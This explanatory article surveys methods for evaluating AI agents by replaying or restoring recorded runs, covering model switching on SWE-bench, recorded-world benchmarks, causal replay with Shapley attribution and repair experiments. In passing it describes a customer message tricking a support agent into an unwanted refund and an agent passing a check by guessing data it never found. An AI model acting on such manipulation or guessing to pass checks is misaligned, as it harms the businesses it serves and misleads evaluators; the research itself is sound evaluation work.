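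Gonuguntla measured the problem by running the switches live on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed subset of SWE-bench. The agent worked only through shell commands and had at most 50 steps. Gonuguntla used two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, both at temperature 0.

In half of the original runs, the small model started and the large one could take over. The other half tested the reverse. Each direction had three sets of 30 tasks: one at full difficulty, one with easy tasks, and one with easy tasks and a reminder of the step limit. Gonuguntla chose two points in each run, 30% and 70% of the way through, and did the following at each:

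1. Start a fresh copy of the software environment.
2. Re-execute the recorded commands up to the chosen point.
3. Give the next model the recorded conversation.
4. Let that model continue live until the run ends.

The other model and the original model, which served as a control, each continued once from each point. This produced 717 usable continuations. All but one of the 11,702 re-executed commands gave the recorded return code, a number that shows whether a command succeeded. This is good evidence that the restored environments were close to the originals, though matching codes don't prove that every file and line of output matched.

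Gonuguntla used two main measures of how much a continuation differed from the original run. Edit distance is the number of commands someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run's remaining commands into the other's, divided by the length of the longer list. Replay validity is the share of the original run's remaining commands that come before the first difference. If the original continues with commands A, B, C, D and the new run with A, B, X, D, the edit distance is 0.25 and the replay validity is 50%.

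| Switch | Edit distance, control / switched | Replay validity, control / switched |
|---|---|---|
| Small to large, early | 0.67 / 0.94 | 27.3% / 3.2% |
| Small to large, late | 0.49 / 0.75 | 62.7% / 34.4% |
| Large to small, early | 0.23 / 0.90 | 73.8% / 8.0% |
| Large to small, late | 0.16 / 0.61 | 85.8% / 39.4% |

After an early switch to the large model, 73.9% of continuations differed from the original at the first command, compared with 35.2% of controls. After an early switch to the small model, 76.7% differed, compared with 5.6% of controls. An evaluator who replayed the old log after an early switch would score 92% to 97% of the later decisions against a state that never occurred.

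That range is probably somewhat too high. The comparison requires identical text, so an agent that lists the same files with a slightly different command counts as having left the path. Every later state then counts as wrong, even if the files are the same.

### Why the controls matter

The edit distance was 0.94 after an early upgrade, and 0.67 in the controls, where the small model continued its own run. Even at temperature 0, the small model left the recorded path in 95.5% of those controls. Only the difference of 0.27 is evidence that switching models had an effect.

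The large model repeated itself much more closely, so an early downgrade added 0.66 to the edit distance. Edit distance can't exceed 1, so the upgrades could add at most 0.33 and the downgrades at most 0.77. Both added more than four-fifths of their maximum, so the results don't show that downgrades change more than upgrades. Gonuguntla links the difference between the controls to the two models' compressed number formats, so the experiment compares number formats as well as model sizes.

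The controls also show that a log from one run can be inaccurate for another run of the same model. If someone had used the small model's log to evaluate another run of it, about 73% of the states after the early point would have been wrong.

### Did the switches change who succeeded?

Five continuations that followed a switch had a different final result from the original run, while none of the 359 controls did. If switching made no difference, the chance of all five falling in the switched group would be about 1 in 32. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because four of the five came from two tasks. The original runs also solved only 0% to 3% of the tasks, so few results could change from success to failure.

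Gonuguntla also tried predicting the result of each switch from the second model's own complete run. The predictions were right at least 96.6% of the time, but only because almost every run failed. They missed all three real successes, and both successes they predicted were failures. Always predicting failure would have been more accurate, since it would have been right about those two.

Five cases are very few, and Gonuguntla draws a conclusion only about the direction of the error. The experiment is strong evidence that a replay evaluator would use the wrong states, but it doesn't show that the evaluator would rank routers in the wrong order. Showing that would require models that solve more of the tasks.

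### Perfect fidelity with an unchanged agent

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) reports perfect replay fidelity over 250 replays of five workloads. During replay, the software, agrepl, answers every network request an agent makes with a recorded response, which its documentation, *agrepl* (Taiwrash), describes as "a lookup, not a re-execution".

Gonuguntla's results are consistent with this because agrepl's replays keep the agent and all the answers the same, so each request has a stored answer. Perfect fidelity under those conditions isn't evidence that replay would work for a changed agent that makes different requests. *Replayable Financial Agents* warns that a fixed list of answers isn't enough in that case and that evaluators need an explicit rule for requests without a match.

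A log is more useful when only part of the agent's software changes. Chawla and Koul's Chronicle reruns a repaired tool on a recorded model answer, which must have come before the change. To test this approach, they made 192 mutants of their repaired tools. Tests that ran the tool live caught 51 of the mutants, while replays served entirely from the record caught none.

Of the 141 mutants that survived, 110 behaved the same as the correct tool on the recorded input. For example, changing a limit from "more than" to "at least" makes no difference to a sale far above the limit. The other 31 surviving mutants changed only output that the test deliberately ignored. No surviving mutant let the recorded unsafe action through, but each test covers a single input, so a mutant could still fail on another input.

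### DynamicMCPBench and the case for recorded worlds

Some benchmarks deliberately give new agents a recorded world. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) builds its recordings from 121 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. An agent first completes each task live. The benchmark stores the tools' answers and derives a list of effects that a correct run must produce, such as finding a particular value. It then tests other agents on the stored answers.

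Live servers change. When Kamiński and colleagues re-executed 246 of the original runs, only 33% of the completed calls gave the same result as before. Nearly all the others still worked but returned something different. Developer tools gave the same result 90% of the time, while searches of scholarly and government sources did so only 19% to 25% of the time. If the benchmark scored agents on live servers, their scores would depend on the date and on which topics came up. This is a good argument for using recorded worlds to compare agents fairly.

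The drawback is that an agent can fail by finding a new route. Agents may reorder independent steps and make extra calls, but a call with no recorded counterpart returns an error. In the three-step example, model B would get an error when it requested "dates", and the benchmark would mark its correct approach as a failure. For 15.5% of the required tool calls, the benchmark lists more than one acceptable tool, but the stored answers cover only the tools the original run used.

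Kamiński and colleagues therefore describe the scores as lower bounds. The best of 24 models passed all three attempts on 51.2% of the 750 tasks. When people reviewed one model's results, they agreed with about 95% of the passes but only 74% of all verdicts. Most of the errors were therefore results wrongly marked as failures, though missing routes aren't the only possible cause.

This could affect rankings if some models tend to take the same routes as the agent that made the recording. GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of the tasks that its own model family had written and 46.4% of the rest. The gap could also exist because its family wrote easier tasks, and the average advantage across models whose families wrote tasks was only half a point. Excluding tasks written by each model's own family moved GLM-5.1 from second place to third and otherwise hardly changed the order.

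### Restoring a state and running live

Evaluators can avoid missing answers by using the log only up to the point of change. They restore the state at that point, make the change, and let the agent continue live. Since the agent may succeed or fail by chance, they repeat this several times and compare the results with continuations without the change.

Shah's Causal Agent Replay uses this method to find the step that caused a failure. Suppose a customer's message tricks a support agent into issuing a refund. The call to the refund tool carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier, so blaming the call would be a mistake. The software returns to a step, has the same model decide again, and measures how often the run still fails. It can also force an action, change a tool's answer, edit the conversation, or switch models.

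Restarting a run at an early step also repeats the decisions at every later step. In a hypothetical example, a failed run fails again 40% of the time when restarted at step 1 or step 2, and 100% of the time when restarted at step 3. Step 1 may have been harmless, since restarting there also repeats the decision at step 2. Shah's rule selects step 2 because it is the latest step at which a new decision clearly changes the outcome.

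Some failures have two causes. In one of Shah's tests, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each has a 30% chance of doing so. If the model makes one decision again in a failed run while the other stays wrong, the failure rate falls from 100% to 30%. Each step therefore seems responsible for 70 percentage points, but making both decisions again lowers the rate by only 91 points, to 9%.

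Shah divides the responsibility between the two steps with Shapley values, a method from game theory. Keeping one step's wrong decision raises the failure rate by 21 points (from 9% to 30%) if the other step gets a new decision, and by 70 points (from 30% to 100%) if the other step stays wrong. Each step's value is the average of these increases, 45.5 points, and the two values add up to the correct total of 91. Shah's software estimated 44 and 45.

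These tests used small artificial models with known causes. They show that the calculations work, but not that the method finds the right step in real agents' failures.

### Repair or luck

An agent that fails may succeed on the next attempt without any repair. In *Repair or Resample*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failures by three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Restarting the whole task up to three times succeeded in 6.90% of cases. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer did worse (4.29%), as did adding a second agent to criticise it (3.73%).

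Chance also produced some successes. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 39 failed at least once. Some successes were also guesses. In one task, the system had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. It never found the data, but it guessed 30% from general weather patterns and the checker accepted the answer.

Their own method looks for a suspicious step, restores the run at that point with a tool called SymTrace, and adds a specific instruction. SymTrace serves recorded answers up to the chosen step, stopping if a request doesn't match the recording, and then lets the system continue live. This repaired 20.15% of the failures with a single attempt, while intervening at a random step repaired 3.73%, so the improvement is unlikely to come from the restart alone. The experiment can't separate the effect of choosing the right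 step from that of the instruction.

Luan and colleagues also tested restoration without a repair. The same failure returned in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% after a complete restart. The advantage over restarting was larger when restoration preserved more of the run, rising from 9.8 percentage points for two or three steps to 25.7 points for nine or more. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, so these figures contain some error.

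Even an exact restoration doesn't control what happens next. In one case, Wikipedia answered the original request but rejected the same request during the replay because it had received too many.

### ReplayRCA and the unchanged runs

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, include unchanged runs in every score. They had 13 models examine failed runs by agents in OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online shop. Each model could replace one action at one step. The software rebuilt the run up to that step and checked that every earlier observation matched byte for byte. The original agent then continued five times after the replacement and five times after its own original action:

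score = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Seven models replaced that email, and all five continuations then succeeded. Only one of five succeeded with the original email, so each model scored +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier, and none of its five continuations succeeded. Three of five succeeded with the original refund, so Gemini scored −60 points.

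Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest average at +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Subtracting the results of the unchanged runs can change the models' order. Agents succeeded more often after Claude Fable 5.1's replacements (47.7%) than after Claude Opus 5.5's (45.5%), but Opus 5.5 had the higher final score, 42.9 against 36.1.

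The unchanged runs also have to start from the same step as the changed runs. Canale and Soulis selected failures from which the agent rarely recovered when it restarted at its first irreversible action, such as a refund. It succeeded in 3.5% of those restarts but in 27.7% of restarts from random steps, so subtracting a single recovery rate from every score would have been wrong.

A high score shows that a correction works, but the correction may not address the original cause. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and then refunds the wrong amount at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy at step 5 or correcting the refund at step 40 could lead to success.

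A high score also doesn't show that a model could have prevented the failure. Canale and Soulis also had models watch the same runs without knowing how they ended, and gave them one chance to replace an action. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it examined completed failures but +30.6 when it watched the runs.

The method needs failures that recur. All 62 failed runs came from small models, 41 of them from a single model. When Canale and Soulis tried a stronger agent on 70 tasks, it failed only three repeatedly. On each of the three, it then recovered in 60% to 80% of unchanged continuations, so none was suitable for the benchmark.

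### What these studies should report

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers need an experiment of this kind before they claim that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour. Someone who only reads a finished transcript can't tell a cause from something that happened alongside it. Researchers should restore the state, change only the suspected cause in the history, and let the same agent continue. For example, they could correct an earlier error in the conversation, or replace the conversation with harmless text of the same length to test whether length alone affects the behaviour.

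Editing the conversation does not undo the agent's actions. If an agent has refunded the wrong order, a researcher can remove the mistake from the text, but the refund stays in the database. That experiment measures the effect of seeing the mistake. To measure the mistake's whole effect, the researcher has to restart from a point before the refund.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also want each study to report how often an unchanged restored run matches the original. They found no such measurement in the earlier methods they examined, including Causal Agent Replay. Their AgentCE-Bench tests showed that comparing restored copies only with one another isn't enough.

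Gonuguntla's controls compare restored runs with the original, but they do not separate restoration errors from the model's own variation. In ReplayRCA, both groups of continuations start from a restored state, so comparing them would not reveal an error they share, though ReplayRCA's check of earlier observations makes such an error less likely.

The right way to check a restored run depends on what the study claims. If the study compares individual paths, the restored run should exactly match the original when both receive the same random draws. If it compares success rates, the restored and original rates should agree within a margin the researchers set in advance.

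Exact matching may be impossible with a hosted model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to a hosted model using the same seed, and none of the four comparable pairs of answers matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Comparing success rates is an alternative, but it takes many runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculate that an experiment they have designed but not carried out could detect differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points, using 288 restored states with three runs per condition.
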